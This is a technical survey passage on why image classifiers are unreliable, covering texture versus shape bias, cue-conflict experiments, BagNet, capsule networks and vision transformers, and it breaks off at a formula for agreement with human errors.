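# New architectures and error correction as remedies for unreliable image classifiers

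## How image classifiers fail and what reliance on texture means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "typewriter". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. A good classifier makes few mistakes on photographs much like those in its training set. But it may mislabel objects that a child could name if the photograph has fog added, is replaced by a pencil drawing, or is overlaid with a faint pattern computed to cause errors. A classifier is reliable if it still gives the right answer when images differ from the training images, whether by accident or by design.

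One explanation for these failures, influential in the field since 2018, is that the networks rely on texture, the repeated fine patterns of a surface such as fur or scales, where people rely on shape. Some researchers conclude that the networks need a different architecture, the fixed design of layers and connections. Others would keep the network and correct its errors. Both proposals depend on some idea of how a network turns a picture into a label.

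### From pixels to a label

Most of the experiments use ImageNet, the photograph collection behind an annual competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that "trained on ImageNet" usually refers to the competition's 2012 data. Those data cover 1,000 categories and are weighted toward dogs, with 118 breeds. About 1.28 million photographs are used for training and another 50,000 for testing. Researchers report either top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's first choice is right, or top-5 accuracy, the share for which the right label is among its first five choices.

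Researchers usually test ResNet-50, a convolutional network (CNN) from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) by He, Zhang and colleagues. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 filters, each a small block of weights covering seven by seven pixels. The network places each filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, perhaps an edge running from dark to light. The network then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole picture, producing a 112 by 112 map of responses for each filter.

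Later layers do the same to the previous layer's maps, so their filters respond to combinations of edges, then to combinations of those combinations. Between layers, the network sets negative responses to zero. Without a step like this, all the layers together would amount to a single weighted sum. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks of three layers each, and a shortcut around each block adds the block's input x to its output F(x), giving F(x) + x. The block therefore only has to learn a correction to its input, which made very deep networks practical to train. The last block produces 2,048 maps, each seven positions wide and seven high. The network averages each map into one number, and a final layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 class scores. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

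Training starts from arbitrary weights. The procedure repeatedly runs a batch of photographs through the network, compares the predicted probabilities with the correct labels, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It doesn't specify shape or texture, so the network can learn any regularity that raises the probability of the correct label.

The receptive field of a unit in such a network is the region of the image that can affect its output. It grows with depth, so a three-by-three filter on top of another three-by-three filter covers five pixels by five. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2019 article, derives the general formulas, and the accompanying *receptive field* code library lists 483 pixels for ResNet-50, more than twice the width of its input. In theory, the last convolutional layer therefore has access to the whole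 object. However, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that the influence of pixels tends towards a bell curve around the centre of the field, so the effective region is only a fraction of the theoretical one. For example, a unit whose receptive field covers a whole elephant may respond mostly to a patch of its flank.

### Three kinds of failure

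Corruptions are accidental changes such as noise, blur or fog. The standard test for them is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs, at five severities each. The score is a classifier's accuracy averaged over all these corruptions. On this test, ResNet-50 made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the present era of image recognition. But ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean photographs, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only the additional errors that corruption caused, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

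Classifiers can also fail on undamaged images of a kind they weren't trained on. ImageNet's collectors had instructions to gather photographs and leave out paintings and drawings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys, tattoos and embroideries. ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.9% on ordinary photographs of those classes to 63.9% on the renditions. The paper also tested the effect of a change in location. Networks trained to classify North American storefronts made about twice as many errors on French ones, and none of the training methods tested helped much.

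Adversarial perturbations differ from both because an attacker chooses them. The attacker computes whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts each pixel a tiny amount in that direction. One common attack takes a single such step, and a stronger one takes many. The altered image can look unchanged to a person. The relevant score is worst-case accuracy, which is how often the network is right under the most damaging change within a small size limit. A network can do well on average under random disturbances and still fail on a specific change that a search will find.

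In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured how well 326 networks handled corruption, new kinds of image and attacks. ResNet-50 kept 51% of its ordinary accuracy under corruption, 50% on new kinds of image and 3% under attack. Across all the networks, resistance to attack had no statistically significant correlation with either of the other two abilities. On this much larger sample, the answer to the title question of *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) is close to yes.

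A remedy for one failure may not help with another and can do harm, so calling a classifier "robust" means little without naming the disturbance. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, is the clearest example. When Hesse and colleagues compared matched networks, it raised the share of accuracy that survived an attack from 12% to 52%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 82% to 74% and performance under corruption did not improve. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 did worse on the renditions than the ordinary one, with an error rate of 68.6%. In Hesse and colleagues' data, a long modern training recipe raised the share of accuracy that survived an attack from 12% to 47% but lowered the share that survived corruption from 50% to 6%.

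The ResNet-50 figures also describe an older generation of networks. Today's large networks learn from hundreds of millions of web pictures, many of them already blurry or noisy, so the distortions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six artificial distortions, including mosaics of smaller pictures and overlaid stickers, and tested 58 networks and 19 people. The best networks matched or beat the best people, but they seem to recognize images differently, since their mistakes agreed only weakly with human mistakes. One very large network still fell from 99.8% on clean photographs in 16 broad categories to 24.6% with the stickers added, although the designers had deliberately set the highest severities near the limit of what people or a reference network could manage.

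### The cue-conflict experiment

Until 2018, the usual account of convolutional networks was that they recognise objects by shape. Early layers were thought to find edges, middle layers to assemble them into wheels and windows, and late layers to assemble those into cars. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this against a rival account in which texture matters more than the object's overall form. The paper defines shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including inner contours, and texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. A picture crammed with bottles therefore counts as a texture, even though a single bottle has a shape.

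The first comparisons removed cues one at a time. People and networks both did well on ordinary and grey-scale pictures of objects. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on line drawings. These results fit a reliance on texture, but they also fit the possibility that the networks failed on line drawings because they had not been trained on any.

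The cue-conflict test was meant to avoid this problem. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 everyday categories such as cat, elephant, clock and bottle. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. Then they merged pairs by style transfer, a procedure that adjusts an image until its layout matches one picture and its fine surface statistics match another. The best-known image shows a cat with elephant skin. They made five images for each pairing of shape category and texture category, 1,280 in all, but left out of the analysis the 80 in which the two categories were the same, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture.

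Each human trial showed an image for a fifth of a second, then a burst of visual noise to cut short further processing, then a grid of 16 icons to click on. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told people that there was no right or wrong answer. The study gathered 48,560 trials from 97 observers over nine experiments, but only ten people took the cue-conflict test under neutral instructions, so the central result is narrower than those totals suggest. Twenty more took control versions of the test. People told to go by shape answered almost exactly like those given neutral instructions, and people told to go by texture still often gave the shape.

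| Observer | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The figures in the middle column have since become a standard score, the shape bias. If n_s is the number of images on which the answer matches the shape and n_t the number on which it matches the texture, then

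shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) gives the same definition in words. Suppose a network classifies 1,200 conflict images and names the shape on 150, the texture on 450 and something else on the remaining 600. Its shape bias is 150 / (150 + 450), or 0.25. A second network that names the shape on 15 images, the texture on 45 and something else on 1,140 also has a shape bias of 0.25, although it has recognised almost nothing. The score measures the share of shape answers among those that match either cue, and doesn't show how many answers match neither. In the original experiment, a substantial share of answers from both people and networks matched neither, because the automatic merging produced many images that were hard to recognise as anything.

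The measurement has held up. Hesse and colleagues obtained 0.22 for ResNet-50 seven years later. But *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the test measures what networks depend on. In 2018 the result seemed to explain several failures. Noise and rain disturb fine surface patterns but leave an object's outline largely intact, so a classifier that relied on outlines should cope better. Geirhos and colleagues proposed reliance on outlines as a simple explanation of why people cope so well.

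### BagNet and the sufficiency of small patches

Texture can decide a classifier's answer when cues conflict, and *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) tests whether it is also enough on its own. The paper introduces BagNet, a network that has access to nothing else. BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its three-by-three filters replaced by filters a single pixel wide, which stops the receptive field from growing. Its topmost units respond to patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. The largest of these patches covers about 2% of the area of a picture 224 pixels wide.

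BagNet turns each patch into 2,048 numbers and uses them to compute a score for every class. It then averages the scores over all patches and chooses the class with the highest average. A patch's position in the picture makes no difference, and neither does its relation to other patches, so a picture of five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of an actual bicycle. The name comes from the "bag of words", an old technique for sorting documents that counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order.

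BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet with 33-pixel patches and 80.5%, level with AlexNet, with 17-pixel patches. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for 9-pixel patches and 92.9% for an unmodified ResNet-50. Because BagNet's scores are simple averages over patches, one can trace which patches led to a decision. Brendel and Bethge found that the evidence for "tench", a large fish, often came from human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers pose with their catch. Pieces of green cucumber led the network to label a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple.

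These numbers show that local evidence can be enough to classify ImageNet images. A network could score nearly as well as ResNet-50 without representing how an object's parts are arranged, and training does not reward it for doing more than the task requires. The numbers do not show that texture in the narrow sense is enough, because a patch 33 pixels wide can contain an eye or a beak, which is local shape. They give even less support to the claim that ordinary networks work the way BagNet does.

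Brendel and Bethge tested that last point and found that the answer depended on the network. VGG-16, an older design, behaved much like BagNet. When they scrambled pictures into texture-like versions, its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize. The researchers also blanked out patches of a picture one at a time, added up the losses in class score, and compared the sum with the loss from blanking the same patches all at once. For BagNet, the two must match when the patches are far enough apart. For VGG-16, they nearly matched when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. They matched less closely in deeper networks, where distant parts of the picture affected one another's contribution to the score.

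Brendel and Bethge also masked the 100 small squares that BagNet's evidence maps marked as most important, about an eighth of the picture. VGG-16 then gave its leading class an average probability of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for ResNet-50 and 0.39 for the much deeper ResNet-152. The masked regions therefore matter to all of these networks, but the deeper ones can draw more on the rest of the picture. This supports Brendel and Bethge's conclusion that many networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part", but not a much stronger one.

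### Four responses

Researchers have drawn incompatible conclusions from these findings. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that convolution itself causes reliance on texture and that only new architectures will remove it. Geirhos and colleagues blamed the training data, because training ResNet-50 on restyled images raised its shape bias without any change to its design. Burgert and colleagues question whether convolutional networks rely mainly on texture at all, since the networks in their tests depended mainly on local shape. That dispute is still open, because *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) recalibrated this kind of test and again found more reliance on texture than on shape. Another approach accepts that classifiers will make errors and corrects them, either by assigning each class a string of bits with enough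 redundancy to tolerate a few wrong ones, or by adding a small external classifier, called a corrector, that replaces the network's answer when it is likely to be wrong.

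## The case for replacing the convolutional network, and its first test in capsule networks

Ali Kayyam of BrainChip, which makes brain-inspired computer chips, argued against convolution in *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper concerns purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which signals run only from input to output. Kayyam holds that these networks will keep favouring texture no matter how much data they are trained on, and that fixing this requires designs that can process an object as a whole.

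The argument for replacing convolutional networks starts from their reliance on texture over shape, even when shape alone would have been enough to get the answer right. A cue-conflict test can measure this bias.

Kayyam blames flawed methods for other researchers' findings that networks use shape. In the images of Geirhos and colleagues, style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which made the scenes unnatural and added texture cues. Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, but in Kayyam's view neither removal was complete, so a network could still use what was left. Kayyam prefers a 2018 design by Baker and colleagues that confines the texture to the object and leaves the background neutral. The disagreement is also partly about definitions, because Kayyam does not count a network as seeing shape if it responds to fragments of an outline without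 representing how they fit together. Both objections can be tested, the first by making the backgrounds neutral and the second by keeping the fragments but rearranging them.

The central premise is that the design of convolutional networks causes them to rely on texture more than shape. Because the filters are small, the first layers detect only fine local patterns. Pooling, which merges neighbouring responses into one number, then discards the exact positions that define an object's overall form. A deep convolutional network can still represent shape, since its receptive fields can cover the whole picture, so the claim must be that training tends to settle on texture. Researchers could test this by varying the design while holding the data fixed, then varying the data while holding the design fixed.

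The most contentious step in Kayyam's argument is the claim that better data cannot help. Kayyam grants that restyled training images change a network's answers, but maintains that they leave the mechanism intact and that the network returns to texture when the images change again. Researchers could observe that return, but whether the mechanism stays intact is much harder to test because they have no agreed way to measure it. The abstract makes a weaker claim, attributing the bias to architecture "rather than data or optimization alone", which leaves room for training to contribute. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues retrained is evidence against Kayyam's position. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) adds to that evidence, reporting that neither attention nor brain-like designs changed texture bias substantially.

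Kayyam wants networks to balance texture with other cues rather than ignore it, because texture can help distinguish similar classes. The proposed replacements are of three kinds. Equivariant networks build symmetries such as rotation into the filters, so the network does not have to learn them from examples. Recurrent networks send signals sideways and backwards as well as forwards. Part-based designs represent an object's parts and how they relate. Of these designs, Kayyam singles out capsule networks as the "natural candidate for configural shape understanding".

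### Squares and circles

Kayyam's own experiment uses 28-by-28-pixel images. In the 5,000 training images, every square has stripes and every circle has dots, while size and position vary at random. A network can therefore solve the task by shape or by texture. Kayyam trained each network from scratch, without the usual distortions of the training images, and averaged the results of ten runs. The 2,000 test images came in four versions: the pairing used in training, the reverse pairing, texture filling the whole image, and shape with a neutral surface.

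All the networks were nearly perfect on the familiar pairing of shape and texture. Accuracy collapsed when the pairing was reversed, because the networks followed the texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam found the same pattern with textured versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Removing a cue and setting cues against each other both showed a reliance on texture here, so Kayyam concludes that the two kinds of test do not really conflict.

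This is clean evidence of a preference for texture, but weak evidence that convolution causes it, because one of the networks was a multilayer perceptron, which has no local filters or pooling. Each of its first-layer units connects to every pixel. Kayyam included it because any reliance on texture in such a network would have to come from the data, and it too did better with texture alone. The pictures themselves are a more likely cause, since stripes and dots differ across the whole surface, whereas a small square and a small circle differ mostly at the corners.

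Kayyam gets better support from a sparse convolutional network, which turns off its weaker internal responses. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) had already proposed this approach for raising shape bias. With the same data and training objective, the sparse network did substantially better on the reversed pairing and on shape alone, and did no worse on the familiar pairing. So changing a network's design can change which cue it uses. However, the gain disappeared on the textured digits and clothing, and Kayyam presents the sparse network as a proof of principle, not as a remedy.

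### How a capsule network works

An ordinary unit outputs a single number, roughly how strongly some feature is present. A capsule is a group of units whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length represents the network's confidence that a thing is there, and its direction encodes properties such as position, size and tilt. If the thing moves, the direction should change but the length should stay the same. OATML's *Are capsules a good idea?* (2020), a post from an Oxford machine-learning group, links the idea to a psychological theory that people recognise complex objects as arrangements of a few simple forms.

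Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published the best-known capsule network in 2017. It begins with two ordinary convolutional layers, each with 256 nine-by-nine filters. The network groups the second layer's 256 maps into 32 sets of eight, which gives 32 capsules of eight numbers at each position. A 40-by-40-pixel image produces 4,608 of these low-level capsules. The next layer has ten capsules of 16 numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

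Every low-level capsule casts a vote for every digit. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, write the vote of capsule i for class j as

û_j|i = W_ij u_i,

where u_i is the capsule's vector and W_ij is a transformation matrix that the network learns in training. The vote is a prediction of the whole from the part. In a network for faces, a capsule that detects a nose at some position and tilt would predict the position and tilt of the face it belongs to, and a mouth capsule would do the same. On a real face the two predictions coincide. If someone has pasted the mouth above the nose, they don't.

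The network adds up the votes for each class, each with a weight c_ij:

s_j = Σ_i c_ij û_j|i.

It then applies the squashing function, which keeps the direction of s_j and shrinks its length to below 1 so that the length can serve as a probability:

v_j = (‖s_j‖² / (1 + ‖s_j‖²)) · (s_j / ‖s_j‖).

Suppose two votes of length 1 both count in full. If they point the same way, their sum has length 2, which squashing turns into 0.8. If they are at right angles, the result is about 0.67, and if they point in opposite directions, they cancel to zero. So agreement between parts raises the probability of the class.

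The weights come from a procedure called routing by agreement, or dynamic routing:

c_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σ_k exp(b_ik).

Each b_ij normally starts at zero, so a capsule first divides its vote equally among the ten digits. After computing v_j, the network adds to b_ij the dot product v_j · û_j|i, which is large when the vote points the same way as the total. It then recalculates the weights and totals, typically for three rounds. A capsule ends up giving most of its vote to the digit for which its vote best matches those of the other capsules.

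Training pushes the correct digit's capsule towards a length of at least 0.9 and the others towards 0.1 or less. A second small network redraws the picture from the correct capsule alone, and its errors add a mild penalty that favours keeping details such as slant and stroke width in the capsule.

### Tests on distorted digits

The standard test of capsule networks is to train a network on upright MNIST digits, placed at random on a black 40-by-40-pixel background, and then test it on AffNIST, a set of distorted versions. These digits are rotated by up to 20 degrees, slanted by up to 45 degrees, scaled by up to a fifth, and shifted by up to eight pixels. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton's capsule network scored 79% on AffNIST, compared with 66% for their convolutional baseline, and this result did much for the reputation of capsules.

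Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, suspected that the baseline was a poor example of a convolutional network. The baseline fed its feature maps into fully connected layers, which have separate weights for every position, so what it learned about a stroke in one place did not carry over to another. Gu and colleagues built a simpler convolutional network from the capsule network's own two convolutional layers, followed by global average pooling (the averaging step near the end of ResNet-50) and an output layer. They stopped training each network when it reached about 99.2% accuracy on normal digits, so that differences in general accuracy would not affect the comparison.

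| Network | Weights (millions) | Normal digits | Distorted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional baseline | 35.4 | 99.22% | 66% |
| Capsule network | 13.5 | 99.23% | 79% |
| Capsule network without routing | 13.5 | 99.22% | 81.81% |
| Capsule network with shared matrices | 7.5 | 99.22% | 89.03% |
| Capsule network with shared matrices, without routing | 7.5 | 99.23% | 93.21% |
| Convolutional network with global average pooling | 5.3 | 99.22% | 94.11% |

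The plain convolutional network beat the original capsule network by 15 points with well under half as many weights. It beat the best capsule variant by less than one point, too small a lead to mean much because repeated runs of that variant differed by more than that.

Gu and Tresp developed that variant to fix a limitation in the original. Each low-level capsule covers one fixed patch of the picture and has its own matrices, which are trained only on strokes that appear in that patch. When the digit is rotated, an unfamiliar stroke lands there. Gu and Tresp made the network more reliable by having all the capsules share one matrix per class. But Gu and colleagues later pointed out that a capsule layer with shared matrices and no routing does essentially the same calculation as convolution followed by global average pooling, so the change also made the capsule network more like the convolutional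 network it was supposed to replace.

Gu and colleagues also trained the improved capsule network without early stopping, changing one component at a time. Adding routing lowered its accuracy on distorted digits from 93.55% to 90.07%. Going back to separate matrices lowered it to 80.49%, and leaving out the squashing function lowered it to 80.42%. Dropping the redrawing penalty made almost no difference.

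Gu and Tresp use algebra to explain why routing, the signature feature of the design, would fail to help. The total for a class is Σ c_ij W_ij u_i, and training could learn the product of the weight c_ij and the matrix W_ij as a new matrix W′_ij, which gives Σ W′_ij u_i with no routing. The algebra is not quite conclusive, because a fixed matrix can absorb only a fixed weight and routing computes new weights for every picture. The experiments partly fill this gap. Without routing, votes for the correct class still agreed increasingly as training went on. When Gu and Tresp treated the routing weights as constants while calculating how to adjust the network, the adjustments were nearly the same.

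Discarding spatial relationships was an advantage on distorted digits, which is awkward for Kayyam, who argues against convolution partly because pooling discards them. A network does better on this test if it ignores, within limits, where strokes fall, and white digits on black have hardly any texture to mislead it. The test measures tolerance of slants and shifts, which is a real form of reliability but weak evidence of whether a network represents the arrangement of parts.

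Gu and colleagues also tested the networks on overlapping digits, counting an answer as correct only if the network named both. The capsule network comfortably beat the network with global average pooling, which did worse because averaging blends the evidence for the two digits. In a separate comparison of components, routing raised accuracy from 90.07% to 93.26%. But a convolutional network with fully connected layers and filters as large as the capsule network's reached 97.11%, compared with 95.18% for the capsule network. Gu and colleagues attribute the capsule network's good results to its capacity, meaning how much its many separate weights let it fit, and they acknowledge that no single convolutional network won all their tests.

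Gu and colleagues also checked whether capsules encode properties as claimed. If one number in a capsule stands for rotation, then rotating a digit should change that number and leave the rest alone. They scored how concentrated the change was in a few numbers. The capsule network scored 0.0031 for rotation, while a convolutional network with the same squashing function and redrawing penalty scored 0.0325, about ten times as much. Those two components seem worth keeping, and neither needs routing.

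### Traffic signs, photographs and attacks

Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023), in *RobCaps*, reached a more favourable conclusion about capsules, using harder images. Besides digits, they used German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and made shifted, rotated and rescaled versions of both. They compared the 2017 capsule network and a deeper successor, DeepCaps, with two convolutional networks. One had the same depth as DeepCaps but ordinary layers in place of capsules, and the other was ResNet20, a small relative of ResNet-50.

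DeepCaps and the matched convolutional network did about equally well on normal images, but DeepCaps did much better on the distorted versions of all three datasets. ResNet20 beat DeepCaps on distorted digits (96.39% to 87.60%) and distorted traffic signs (89.75% to 81.14%), but lost on distorted photographs (75.84% to 78.66%). Marchisio and colleagues interpret this as a sign that capsules become more useful as images become more complex. That is possible, but the evidence is a three-point margin on one dataset.

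The differences were larger under attack and just as uneven. Against many-step adversarial perturbations of a fixed small size, DeepCaps kept 37.49% accuracy on the photographs and ResNet20 only 1.41%. On digits the order reversed, with DeepCaps at 1.20% and ResNet20 at 86.78%. A second attack, which searches for the smallest change that will fool a network, succeeded every time on the photographs against every network it was tried on, although it had to alter the images more to fool DeepCaps.

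*RobCaps* reports a result on routing consistent with the earlier work. When Marchisio and colleagues cut the three rounds of routing to one, accuracy on the distorted sets rose slightly, from 87.60% to 87.72% on digits, from 84.14% to 84.54% on traffic signs and from 78.66% to 79.86% on photographs. They credit the gains over the matched network to capsules arranged in successive layers. But that network ended in a fully connected layer, like the weak baseline of 2017. ResNet20 used average pooling instead and did better in two of the three comparisons. DeepCaps also has a layer that slides the same weights across all its capsules. Some of its advantage may therefore come from sharing weights, which convolutional networks have always done, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of using vectors.

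### Size, and the direct test of texture

Nearly all this evidence comes from tiny images. Gu and colleagues' digit images were at most 40 pixels wide, and Marchisio and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs to 64 pixels for training. Even on images this small, the original capsule network performed poorly, with 77.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 91.52% for DeepCaps.

One reason is that capsule networks need many weights and much computation. They use a separate matrix for each pairing of a low-level capsule with a class. On the 40-pixel digits, these matrices account for about 5.9 million of the network's 13.5 million weights. Applied unchanged to ImageNet, with pictures 224 pixels wide and 1,000 classes, the 2017 design would have some 346,000 low-level capsules and about 44 billion weights in the matrices alone, whereas ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights in total. Routing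 adds computation because it repeats its calculation several times for every picture. DeepCaps reduces the number of weights by sharing them, and other researchers have sped up routing or removed it. Removing it seems sensible given how little it contributed in these tests, but doing so also takes away the step that was meant to assemble parts into wholes.

None of the distortion tests measures whether capsule networks rely less on texture. *Are Capsule Networks Texture or Shape Biased?*, a 2024 paper from a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested this by comparing several capsule designs with convolutional networks on cue-conflict images. Capsules were expected, from the theory, to favour shape, but they did not do so consistently. Some capsule models recognised shape fairly well but still relied heavily on texture, and as a group they behaved more like convolutional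 networks than like people.

This is the most damaging result for capsules as a remedy, and Kayyam's recommendation of them two years later needs an answer to it. It is less damaging to Kayyam's diagnosis, because capsule networks start with ordinary convolutional layers, and texture could already dominate the features before they reach the capsules. Cue-conflict images also do not isolate the arrangement of parts, since a network can name the shape from one distinctive part. A configural test, which shows the same patches in two different arrangements, would test the diagnosis more directly. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) ran one on 86 convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids of the two, but no capsule networks.

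A newer part-based design had similar trouble. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) tested a network that classifies images by comparing them with learned examples called prototypes. On cue-conflict images, the network with prototypes alone had a texture bias of about 63% for familiar shapes and 73% for unfamiliar ones, between the study's figures for ResNet-50 (55%) and VGG-16 (76%). It improved markedly only when the researchers added a branch that penalises reliance on texture.

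## Attention, larger filters and designs modelled on the brain

Capsule networks leave ordinary convolutional layers in place and are meant to assemble an object's parts afterwards. Other designs change the earlier processing by letting each unit draw on a larger area of the picture, imitating the first stages of primate vision, or using the activity of later layers to revise that of earlier ones. Any of these changes might make a network rely less on texture, but researchers have tested several of them only for reliability.

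### Attention between patches

The Vision Transformer (ViT) of 2020 applied the transformer, a design that had already succeeded with language, to pictures. In its common form, it cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch contains 768 numbers, which the network multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector. It then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position, because attention by itself ignores order. One extra vector, the class token, starts out the same for every picture and gathers information for the final answer.

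Each attention layer computes three new vectors from every patch's vector: a query q, a key k and a value v. The match between the query of patch i and the key of patch j sets how much of patch j's value flows into patch i:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

z_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

The number of entries in each key vector is d, and dividing by its square root keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. Suppose a patch showing a cat's ear gets scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three patches that show the other ear, the tail and some grass. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the first ear's new vector comes mostly from the other ear's patch. The layer runs several such calculations in parallel with different matrices and adds the combined result to the patch's old vector. A small network then processes each vector separately. After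 about a dozen rounds, a final layer turns the class token into class scores.

A convolutional filter combines only neighbouring positions, and its weights are the same for every picture. Attention can connect an ear to a tail in the first layer, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. The network can therefore use the arrangement of distant parts from the start, but it does not have to. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* that attention layers can also behave like convolutions, so a transformer can learn a local strategy if that is enough to get the training labels right.

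### Windows and wider filters

Attention takes a lot of computation because the network computes a weight for every pair of patches. With 196 patches there are 38,416 pairs in each layer, and halving the width of the patches multiplies that by 16. The Swin transformer of 2021 uses patches only four pixels wide, which would mean nearly ten million pairs. It instead computes attention only within windows of seven by seven patches, which leaves about 154,000 pairs. The next layer shifts the windows by three patches, so that patches on either side of an old border share a window. Between stages, the network merges neighbouring patches, until one window covers the whole picture. Swin therefore partly returns to convolution, with local processing first and wide integration later.

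ConvNeXt, from 2022, is a convolutional network with much of the layout and training of a transformer, including an opening layer that cuts the picture into patches. Its filters are seven by seven, and each one processes a single map, which keeps the number of weights down. ConvNeXt classifies ImageNet photographs about as accurately as Swin networks of similar size, so high accuracy does not depend on attention.

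Xiaohan Ding and colleagues went much further in 2022, using 31-by-31 filters. Spanning the same width with three-by-three filters would take 15 layers. Widening the filters should also help more than stacking layers, because the region that effectively influences a unit grows in proportion to filter width but only with the square root of the number of layers. Ding and colleagues reported that their networks had a higher shape bias on cue-conflict images than small-filter networks. This fits the idea that small filters encourage reliance on texture, and it suggests that larger filters could reduce that reliance without abandoning convolution.

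Spreading out the points that a network samples takes less computation. Max pooling replaces each small neighbourhood of responses with its largest value. With a dilation of 2, it samples every second position, so nine samples cover a five-by-five area instead of three by three. Pooling has no weights, so the filters need no retraining. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, January 2026) applied this method to ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, and trained only the final layer on six small datasets. The paper compared the modified network with the standard one and with an earlier version trained on ImageNet with dilated filters.

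To estimate how much a dataset depends on shape, they smoothed away the fine detail in each picture while keeping strong edges, then measured how similar the result was to the original. A score near 1 means there was little texture to remove.

| Dataset | Similarity after smoothing | Standard network | Dilated filters | Dilated pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 57.6% | 53.6% |
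| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 95.0% | 93.4% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 75.1% | 69.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 45.0% | 58.7% |

Sawada and colleagues recommend dilated pooling for datasets that score above 0.8, but it raised accuracy on only two of their four such datasets and lowered it on the other two. Their explanation, that dilation lets the network take in more global shape, is also doubtful. ResNeXt-50 has a single max-pooling layer, close to the input, where dilation adds only four pixels to a receptive field more than 400 pixels wide. The large loss on dog breeds could have occurred because the frozen filters received inputs unlike those they were trained on. The network with dilated filters beat the standard one on all four shape-heavy datasets, but it lost even more accuracy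 on dogs than the network with dilated pooling. The study included no cue-conflict test and no corrupted images, so it does not show that dilation changes shape bias or improves reliability.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

The first direct comparisons, in 2021, favoured transformers. Tuli and colleagues tested four ViTs and a version of ResNet-50, all trained on the same two collections of ImageNet pictures. On cue-conflict images, the transformers had the higher shape bias. Their mistakes also fell on the same images as people's more often than ResNet's did, after a correction for agreement by chance:

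κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

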